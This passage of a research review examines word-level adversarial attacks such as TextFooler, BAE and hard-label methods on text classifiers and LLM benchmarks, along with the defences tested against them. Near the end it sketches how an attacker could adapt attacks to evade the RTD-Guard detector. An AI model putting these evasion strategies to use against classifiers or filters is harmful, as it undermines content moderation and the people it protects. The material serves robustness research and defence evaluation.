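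Collections that mix several attacks have had similar problems. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a robustness benchmark, human checks removed around 30–40% of the examples left after earlier filtering because annotators disagreed too much, and around 20–30% because the correct label had changed. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to fool text classifiers. Manual scoring found that only 11% of its altered texts kept their meaning, while the team's own, more lenient reading of a sample found that about 60% did not. One failure changed "a professional athlete" to "a professional maid". Neither paper's results can be attributed to TextFooler or BAE.

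### Why the original papers' ratings were higher

Jin and colleagues reported a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 for TextFooler on MR, which is hard to reconcile with the score of 3.37 out of 5. Part of the gap comes from the question Jin and colleagues asked, since their judges rated whether the texts were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, and that researchers should ask about meaning directly.

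How the texts are presented may also affect human judgments. Hauser and colleagues suspect that workers who compare two long texts do not look closely at a few changed words. Both later teams pointed out the changes.

The two studies also used different samples and judges. On MR, Jin and colleagues' judges rated attacks on an LSTM, which needed slightly fewer changes than attacks on BERT. TextFooler had only two judges per task and BAE had three annotators, so one lenient reader could shift the average considerably.

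Crowdworkers can also misjudge meaning. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The team then added a warning with this example and some test questions. The warning was necessary, but it may also have made workers stricter about borderline synonyms.

The old and new results for TextFooler are similar on labels. Jin and colleagues found that judges gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found only a small drop in correct labels. The later studies are much stronger evidence against the claim that TextFooler preserves meaning than against the claim that it preserves sentiment.

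### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, and some researchers now also use language models to rate the altered texts. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a word-level attack that uses a large language model, and reports that the attack beats earlier ones in both human and GPT-4 evaluations.

A model's ratings are only useful if they agree with people's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on a related task, deciding whether an attack has made a chatbot produce harmful content. The judges substantially overestimated the attacks' success and were, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. One suggested cause is that attacks lead to distorted text unlike the judges' training data. Word substitution also produces strange text, so it may cause similar errors.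 But deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a different task, and the judges could be more or less accurate at it.

### Objections to a strict standard

A classifier's user may care only about the label. A topic classifier should label a business news item as business whether the company is in Singapore or Malaysia, so a changed label is an error even though the two versions report different facts. By this standard, most of TextFooler's successes are valid, at least on short reviews.

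An attacker may also need the altered text to keep its meaning and sound natural. Someone spreading a particular false story needs readers to receive that story, and a phishing email has to persuade its target. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that hate speech has failed if readers no longer perceive it as hateful, even if it gets past the filter.

Other attackers don't need natural text. Readers of an illegally distributed PDF, for example, already know that someone has altered it. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept this point. They say they do not mean to call any attack worse than claimed, and they ask researchers to state which threat they have in mind and choose criteria to match. A text that half its readers find suspicious may also be good enough for an attacker who sends out thousands.

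Strict thresholds also reject good examples along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues criticize TFAdjusted for this, noting that people accepted some substitutions with similarity scores well below its thresholds. In one of the randomly chosen examples that Morris and colleagues publish, TextFooler flipped BERT's label by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". The new phrase is as lukewarm as the old one, but TFAdjusted found no acceptable attack on this review. Its 10.6% success rate on MR is therefore probably lower than the share of reviews for which an attacker could flip BERT's label without changing the meaning.

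It may also be unrealistic to expect perfect texts from any word-level attack. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared algorithms with people who tried to fool a sentiment classifier by changing words. The people's texts read about as naturally as the algorithms' but preserved the sentiment less well.

### Correcting a success rate

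A simple correction multiplies the success rate by the share of successes that readers consider valid:

corrected success rate = attack success rate × share judged valid

The table below applies this to Hauser and colleagues' Yelp success rates, using two definitions of "valid". Under the first, an altered text is valid if readers label it correctly, and the share of valid texts comes from the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Under the second, a text is valid if every substitution preserves the meaning, and the share is Hauser and colleagues' estimate.

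| Definition of a valid success | TextFooler, share valid | TextFooler, corrected rate | BAE, share valid | BAE, corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flipped label | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 31.5% |
| Readers still give the correct label | 85.9% | 77.7% | 55.4% | 17.5% |
| Every substitution preserves the meaning | about 4% | about 4% | about 1% | about 0.3% |

TextFooler's corrected success rate is 78% or 4%, depending on the definition used. The definition affects the rate far more than any difference in software version or search method.

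The calculation assumes that a share measured on one set of texts applies to another. All the figures come from TextAttack's versions of the attacks, which makes this more plausible, but Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked DistilBERT and used shorter texts from three datasets. They also selected altered texts evenly across percentages of changed words, instead of in the proportions that the attacks produce. This may not matter much, because they found no correlation between the percentage of changed words and whether readers gave the correct label.

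The rates in the second row also depend on readers' labels being correct, but readers mislabelled 11.2% of the original texts. If each altered text either keeps or reverses its sentiment, and readers mislabel both kinds at this same rate, then the share of labels that match the original sentiment is 0.888v + 0.112(1 − v), where v is the share of texts that keep their sentiment. Solving for v gives 96% for TextFooler and 57% for BAE, so the corrected rates become 87% and 18%.

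If the other texts became ambiguous instead, so that readers guessed, their expected accuracy is 0.888v + 0.5(1 − v). Solving for v gives 93% for TextFooler and 14% for BAE, which makes their corrected success rates 84% and 4%. TextFooler's rate changes little between the two cases, while BAE's depends heavily on whether the altered texts that lost their meaning reversed the sentiment or just made it unclear.

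Even if validity were measured perfectly, the corrected rate would understate how many reviews an attacker could alter successfully. The attacks stop at the first text that flips the label, so an invalid text ends the search even if a valid one exists. TFAdjusted avoids this by rejecting unacceptable texts and continuing the search, but its success rate then depends on how well its automatic constraints match readers' judgements.

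## How later papers use the two attacks as baselines, 2021 to 2026

Researchers still use TextFooler and BAE as baselines in two ways. Those proposing a new attack try to achieve a higher success rate, and those proposing a defence try to keep a classifier accurate against the two attacks. In both cases, a weak baseline makes the new work look better. A new attack looks stronger if the baseline has strict constraints, and a defence does if the baseline may change only a few words.

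### BAE as an attack to beat

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares BAE with GAversary, a new genetic algorithm. Like Alzantot and colleagues' attack, GAversary keeps a population of altered versions of a text. It picks a word at random, looks for replacements whose vectors suit the four words on either side, and keeps the one that moves the prediction furthest towards a wrong label. It sets no minimum similarity and has no part-of-speech filter.

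The third attack in the comparison is A2T, which uses the target model's gradients to rank words and takes substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings. All three ran in TextAttack. The success rates below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Target model, dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Perturbed words | USE similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
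| WordCNN, MR | BAE | 76.8% | 27.6% | 64.1% | 12.9% | 0.85 | 59 |
| WordCNN, MR | A2T | 76.8% | 44.3% | 42.4% | 13.7% | 0.86 | 16 |
| WordCNN, MR | GAversary | 76.8% | 5.8% | 92.4% | 21.4% | 0.83 | 92 |
| BERT, MR | BAE | 84.2% | 36.5% | 56.7% | 13.7% | 0.85 | 63 |
| BERT, MR | A2T | 84.2% | 59.8% | 29.1% | 12.0% | 0.87 | 18 |
| BERT, MR | GAversary | 84.2% | 19.5% | 76.8% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 133 |
| BERT, AG's News | BAE | 95.1% | 81.6% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 0.93 | 123 |
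| BERT, AG's News | A2T | 95.1% | 82.9% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.91 | 27 |
| BERT, AG's News | GAversary | 95.1% | 73.2% | 23.1% | 12.3% | 0.88 | 218 |

GAversary reduces accuracy the most in every case. Out of 1,000 MR sentences, WordCNN still labels about 276 correctly after BAE and 58 after GAversary. But GAversary does not beat BAE on every metric. It changes about four words in a 20-word sentence, compared with two or three for BAE, uses 55% more queries, and produces text that is less similar to the original.

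BAE succeeds more often than A2T, but A2T needs about a quarter of the queries. A2T uses gradients to rank words, so its 16 queries are fewer than it would take to delete each word of a 20-word sentence in turn. Singh and colleagues treat A2T as a black-box attack, but a customer of a commercial service could not run it without access to the gradients.

GAversary fools the classifier on 218 more sentences than BAE, so the averages cover different texts and don't show how much of GAversary's lead comes from changing more words. Running both attacks with the same cap on changes would help show this.

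GAversary's lack of constraints is another advantage, but it also allows poor substitutions. In one review it turned "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" into "a emphatic, naturally whopping piece". In another it replaced "the" with "per", although its own rules exclude stop words. BAE's version of the first review reads better but replaces "powerful" with "short", which removes the praise.

The choice of baseline probably matters more than any of this. Singh and colleagues did not test TextFooler. In Morris and colleagues' run, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 91.1% of MR sentences, changing 18.9% of the words with 77 queries. GAversary is worse on all three measures. On AG's News, its success rate is 23.1%, compared with 79.5% for TextFooler in the TextAttack paper. These are separate runs, possibly on different copies of BERT, but that could hardly explain a 56-point gap. Even BAE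 reached 81.3% on MR in Lee and colleagues' version, higher than GAversary's 76.8%.

GAversary's query counts seem too low for the method as described. It starts by making five changes to each of at least 20 versions of the text, and each change requires the target model to score several candidates. That would take well over 100 queries before the first round of evolution, yet the average on WordCNN is 92. Many attacks may succeed during this set-up, or TextAttack may not count repeated texts because it caches their results.

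Query counts also predict speed poorly here. GAversary finished a sample of MR against WordCNN in 66 seconds, while BAE took 666, probably because BAE has to run its own language model and USE. Against BERT, where each query takes longer, GAversary was about 4% slower than BAE.

Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for offline security tests, where finding many failures matters more than realistic text. That use is sensible, but the natural baselines for it are other attacks with few constraints.

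### Baselines copied from the original paper

Some papers do not run the baseline themselves. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train an attack that suggests replacements for three important words. The reward is the fall in the probability of the correct label. On SNLI, the paper lists TextFooler with an after-attack accuracy of 4.0%, 60 queries and 18.5% of words changed. These figures and those for MultiNLI are identical to the ones Jin and colleagues published, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them.

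| SNLI, BERT as target model | After-attack accuracy | Queries | USE similarity | Perturbed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 0.45 | 18.5% |
| RL-ATTACK before training | 5.7% | 18 | 0.60 | 6.0% |
| RL-ATTACK after training | 2.0% | 13 | 0.65 | 5.1% |

The percentages of changed words are not comparable, for the same reason as in TextAttack's results on SNLI. Chen and colleagues almost certainly divide by the length of both sentences, since replacing one word in a second sentence of average length would already change 12.5% of it. TextAttack's figure for TextFooler is 7.2%, so the real gap is probably closer to 2 percentage points than to 13. The similarity scores may not be comparable either, since including an unchanged first sentence would raise them.

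The count of 13 queries also excludes those the attack made during training. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little because they train against a cheap model they run themselves. The exclusion would matter to someone attacking a paid service.

Looser constraints also explain part of the result. RL-ATTACK has no grammar check, and the final version gives USE similarity no weight in the reward. In one example, it fools BERT by changing the full stop after "people" to the letter g. On MultiNLI's matched test set, the untrained version lowers accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 9.6% for TextFooler, and training lowers it only a little further, to 0.9%.

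### Attacks that see only the predicted label

An attacker who can't see the classifier's probabilities can't use TextFooler's or BAE's search as published, because the attacker can't tell whether a substitution that leaves the label unchanged has brought the text closer to being misclassified.

Hard-label attacks get around this by working backwards from a text that already fools the classifier. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, describe an early one:

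1. It replaces randomly chosen words with random counter-fitted neighbours of the same part of speech, until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the words.
2. It restores the original words one at a time, starting with those that most improve similarity to the original text, for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. A genetic algorithm then looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed, and accepts only texts that keep the wrong label.

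Suppose the first step turns the review "a funny and touching film" into "a humorous and affecting film", which the classifier labels negative. Restoring "funny" brings back the positive label, so the attack keeps "humorous" and tries restoring "touching" instead. Each query tests whether the label stays negative after a restoration, and the attack identifies the words that matter as the ones it cannot restore.

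Later hard-label attacks mostly keep this random start and improve the repair. TextHoaxer (2022) treats the repair as a problem of moving word vectors and estimates a direction for each word. HQA-Attack (2023) searches for a good direction for each word without querying its whole list of synonyms. LBA proposes random substitutions but sends only the more promising ones to the target model. It selects these by similarity, grammar and fluency, and by how often changing that position has produced a wrong label so far.

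*LBA* does give TextFooler the probabilities it needs in its comparison. The next table shows the results against BERT at the smallest and largest of the three budgets. All the hard-label attacks have the same success rate because they start from the same randomly altered texts and use the rest of their queries only to improve them.

| Dataset, maximum queries | Success, TextFooler | Success, hard-label attacks | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Words changed, LBA |
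|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| MR, 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| AG's News, 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 6.3% | 33.7% | 14.3% |
| AG's News, 300 | 55.9% | 87.7% | 14.4% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Yelp, 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 7.7% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| Yelp, 600 | 80.1% | 99.6% | 8.3% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| IMDB, 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 3.1% | 17.9% | 4.2% |
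| IMDB, 1,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

Surprisingly, attacks with less information succeed more often, partly because of how each method uses its queries. On a 20-word sentence, TextFooler uses about 21 of its 50 queries to rank words before it changes any, while an attack with a random start can flip the label within a few queries.

The other reason is that TextFooler rejects every candidate that fails its sentence-similarity check, so it can run out of options. The hard-label attacks accept any synonym that flips the label and try to improve similarity afterwards. They also keep querying after their first success, while TextFooler stops, which partly explains why LBA changes fewer words at the largest budgets. A fairer test would count a hard-label success only if the final text passed TextFooler's check.

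Comparisons can also mislead when the other attack has a larger query budget than TextFooler. Chen and colleagues list four hard-label attacks that reduce accuracy on SNLI to 1.3%, compared with 4.0% for TextFooler, but each uses 1,000 queries instead of 60. They warn against treating these as like-for-like comparisons.

*LBA* also reports how ten volunteers labelled the altered texts. For each attack, they labelled 50 texts from MR and 50 from IMDB, all of which had fooled BERT at the middle budget.

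| Dataset | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 66.0% | 65.2% | 70.4% |
| IMDB | 88.6% | 88.3% | 90.6% |

On MR, even the best of these attacks seems to change or obscure the sentiment of many texts. LBA's success rate at that budget is 93.6%, and multiplying it by 70.4% gives a corrected rate of 66%. The volunteers did not label TextFooler's texts, so the study can't show whether TextFooler's stricter constraints would have closed the gap.

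### Defences tested under a cap on changes

The usual way to build a classifier from a model like BERT is to add a new output layer with random starting values and train the whole model on labelled texts. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, defend the classifier by keeping the model's original word-prediction task instead. They add a phrase with a blank, such as "This movie is ...", to each input text and train the model to fill the blank with a word that stands for the correct label. The final prediction averages the results for four such phrases.

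Raman and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, using attacks from TextAttack. They let the attacks change at most 30% of the words on AG's News and 10% on the other datasets, and left the query limits unchanged.

The next table gives accuracy before and after TextFooler, averaged over three training runs. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. FreeLB++, from the 2021 defence benchmark *Searching for an Effective Defender*, trains the model on repeatedly shifted word vectors. The last row is for the fill-in-the-blank method with a single shift of that kind added.

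| Training method | SST-2 | AG's News | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer | 93.6% → 40.2% | 94.5% → 42.9% | 80.6% → 28.2% |
| FreeLB++ | 94.0% → 43.4% | 94.4% → 46.9% | 80.6% → 37.2% |
| Fill in the blank | 93.9% → 46.9% | 94.3% → 51.5% | 82.0% → 42.9% |
| Fill in the blank, with shifted vectors | 93.8% → 53.8% | 94.4% → 62.7% | 81.1% → 52.2% |

The fill-in-the-blank method lowers TextFooler's success rate on AG's News from 54.6% to 45.4%, and adding shifted vectors lowers it to 33.6%. Accuracy on unattacked text barely changes.

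Raman and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to having fewer random starting values. When they kept the usual method but removed one randomly initialised layer, accuracy on BoolQ after TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 37.4%. The choice of words to fill the blank matters much less. With "jack" and "john" as the two answer words, accuracy after the attack was 42.1%, almost the same as with meaningful words.

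The caps probably explain much of the accuracy that even the undefended model keeps. TextFooler's success rate against it is 57.1% on SST-2, compared with roughly 87% to 91% against BERT on MR without a cap. Both datasets contain sentences from film reviews. A 10% cap allows only two changes in a 20-word sentence, and TextFooler usually needs three or more on MR. However, the target models differ, and the main results don't include an uncapped run that would measure the effect directly.

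A cap on the number of words an attack can change may alter the ranking of defences as well as their accuracy. For example, a defence might force TextFooler to change three words instead of two, while TextFooler still succeeds every time without a cap. With a two-word cap, that defence would appear to stop every attack. This result is useful if readers would notice a third change, but it doesn't mean that the classifier handles synonyms correctly.

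The caps seem to produce more believable texts. Raman and colleagues showed machine-learning graduate students BoolQ texts that had fooled the best-defended model. The students judged 29% of these to be altered, compared with 6% of the originals, and their accuracy in answering the questions fell from 85% on the originals to 74% on the altered texts. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts of being altered, but those texts were short reviews and the readers were members of the public.

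Raman and colleagues conclude that their method is more robust than its accuracy suggests, because some of the attack's successes are invalid. The same is probably true of the other methods in the table, so this isn't a reason to choose one over another.

### RTD-Guard, a detector tested on both attacks

Instead of changing the classifier, a detector tries to recognise altered texts before anyone relies on their labels. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a public language model whose training task resembles this one. During training, a second model replaces some of the words in a text, and ELECTRA learns to tell which ones. RTD-Guard uses it without further training:

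1. ELECTRA gives each word a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious words.
3. It queries the classifier with the original and the masked text.
4. It flags the text if the probability of the predicted label changes by more than about 0.3.

The reasoning is that an attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, so masking them should undo it. In an unaltered text, the five least natural words are often names or rare terms, and masking these should matter less.

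Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with two simpler detectors. One flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns low probability. The other replaces rare words with more common synonyms and checks whether the prediction changes. The table shows the percentage of altered texts each detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts.

| Dataset | Attack | Surprise score | Rare-word replacement | RTD-Guard |
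|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | TextFooler | 69.5% | 82.4% | 97.5% |
| AG's News | BAE | 23.0% | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 43.9% | 84.6% | 98.5% |
| IMDB | BAE | 23.7% | 62.1% | 98.0% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 39.8% | 84.7% | 99.1% |
| Yelp | BAE | 17.8% | 62.4% | 98.9% |

Both simpler detectors do worse on BAE. BAE uses a language model to choose words that fit their context, so another language model rates them as more probable. The other detector replaces rare words with common synonyms. This often undoes TextFooler's changes, but it can't undo a change from "good" to "bland", because the two aren't synonyms. That is a more likely cause than rarity, since Hauser and colleagues found that BAE's substitutes on AG's News are even rarer in the training data than TextFooler's.

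RTD-Guard's results are strong, but a false-alarm rate of 10% is high for most services. If 10 of every 1,000 incoming texts are altered, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 99 unaltered texts, so only about one in eleven flagged texts would be altered.

Zhu and colleagues also say that the detector can handle BAE's insertions. Their test texts come from TextAttack, which runs only BAE's replacement mode, so these results don't test that claim.

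### Attacks adapted to the defence

The texts in the RTD-Guard test came from an existing collection of attacks on an undefended BERT classifier, so they were not adapted to evade a detector. Raman and colleagues' test is harder in this respect, because TextFooler queried the defended model and could choose words based on its output. But TextFooler still followed its usual rules, which were not designed for that defence.

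An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could change those rules. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which usually leaves the text close to the classifier's decision boundary, where masking a few words can easily reverse the prediction. Suppose the wrong label has a probability of 0.55 and falls to 0.10 after masking. The change of 0.45 is above the detector's limit of 0.3, so it flags the text. If the attack continued until the wrong label reached 0.98, and masking then lowered it only to 0.75, the change would be 0.23 and the text would pass. (These numbers are invented.)

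The attacker could also run ELECTRA privately and discard the substitutes it finds suspicious, without querying the target model. In a long review, the attack could change many more than five words, so that masking five would leave most of the changes in place. These strategies would have drawbacks, such as more changed words and more failures, and they might not work often. But only a test against such an attack could show that, because a high detection rate on ordinary TextFooler texts is little evidence of how well the defense would handle these strategies.

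A change to a classifier can lower TextFooler's success rate without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a service rounds its probabilities so that the predicted label gets 1 and the others get 0. Every text keeps its label, so every adversarial example still works. But TextFooler now gives most words an importance of 0, and it keeps a substitution only if that change flips the label by itself. Its success rate would fall sharply, and a paper that tested only TextFooler and BAE could report a large gain in robustness. A hard-label attack uses only the predicted label, so it would succeed as often as before. One such attack succeeded 90.7% of the time against BERT on MR with 50 queries.

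If a defence mainly makes adversarial examples harder for a greedy search to find, TextFooler will fail more often and the classifier will look more robust than it is.

Fixed attacks are still useful for rejecting defences. If TextFooler easily breaks a defended classifier, the defence is weak and no adapted attack is needed to show it. Fixed attacks also allow defences to be compared with less work. According to Raman and colleagues, a single attack took about a day on one graphics processor across their training runs, and designing an attack for each defence would take much more work.

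### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can act as a classifier if a user asks it to answer with one label from a list. If the user runs the model on their own computer, they can also read the probability of each label, which is all TextFooler and BAE need.

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, applied BAE to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 285 questions. BAE could change the instructions and the question but not the four answers. They then gave the altered questions to all three models.

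| Model that BAE attacked | Accuracy, Mistral-7B | Accuracy, Qwen2-7B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 69% | 53% |

BAE flipped between 20% and 30% of the target models' correct answers. The altered questions also lowered the other models' accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Some of the changes therefore probably made questions harder in general or even changed the correct answer, as replacing one technical term in an exam question can easily do.

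The effect is large enough to change which model scores highest. Qwen2-7B leads on the original questions, but Llama-3.1-8B leads by eight points on those altered to fool Qwen2-7B. Dubrovsky and colleagues strengthened this effect by accepting only changes that left the other models' answers correct. When they targeted Mistral-7B, its accuracy fell to 46%, while the other two models stayed at 74% and 71%. Some of their other results with this rule come from a small subset of chemistry questions.

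Larger models were not clearly safer. In the Llama 3.2 family, BAE lowered the accuracy of both the 3-billion and the 11-billion-parameter model by 17 points. A similar comparison for Qwen2 is less reliable because it lists Qwen2-7B at 69% accuracy after BAE, while the main results list 52% for the same model and attack. The 69% matches the result for questions aimed at Llama, so it is probably a copying error.

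Customers of commercial models often lack the access these experiments depend on. According to *LBA*, most commercial services don't return probabilities, and attackers also have to consider the price of each query and the risk that many similar requests will expose them. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler run against BERT used 1,134 queries per IMDB review. At that rate, attacking 1,000 reviews of average length would send the model about 244 million words. *LBA*'s smallest budget for IMDB, 400 queries per review, would reduce this to 86 million.

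*LBA* tested two open models, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, and a model labeled GPT-4o, although the settings list a "mini" version. It used only hard-label attacks and the smallest budgets, so it has no TextFooler results to compare. The table shows the average percentage of words that LBA changed.

| Dataset, maximum queries | BERT | Vicuna | LLaMA 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 | 14.0% | 11.4% | 14.9% | 19.8% |
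| Yelp, 200 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 12.9% | 22.3% |

Fooling GPT-4o took many more changes, about 34 words in a Yelp review of average length, and the USE similarity was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for BERT. With so many changes, the model's new answer is more likely to be correct for the altered text. *LBA*'s human evaluation covers only attacks on BERT, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

Language models can also give different answers to the same text. Dubrovsky and colleagues turned this randomness off, but *LBA*'s settings for LLaMA 2 and Vicuna left a little. If a model gives different labels similar probabilities for a review, a changed label may be due to chance rather than the new words. An attacker who sees only the label can check by repeating the query, but each repeat uses part of the query budget.
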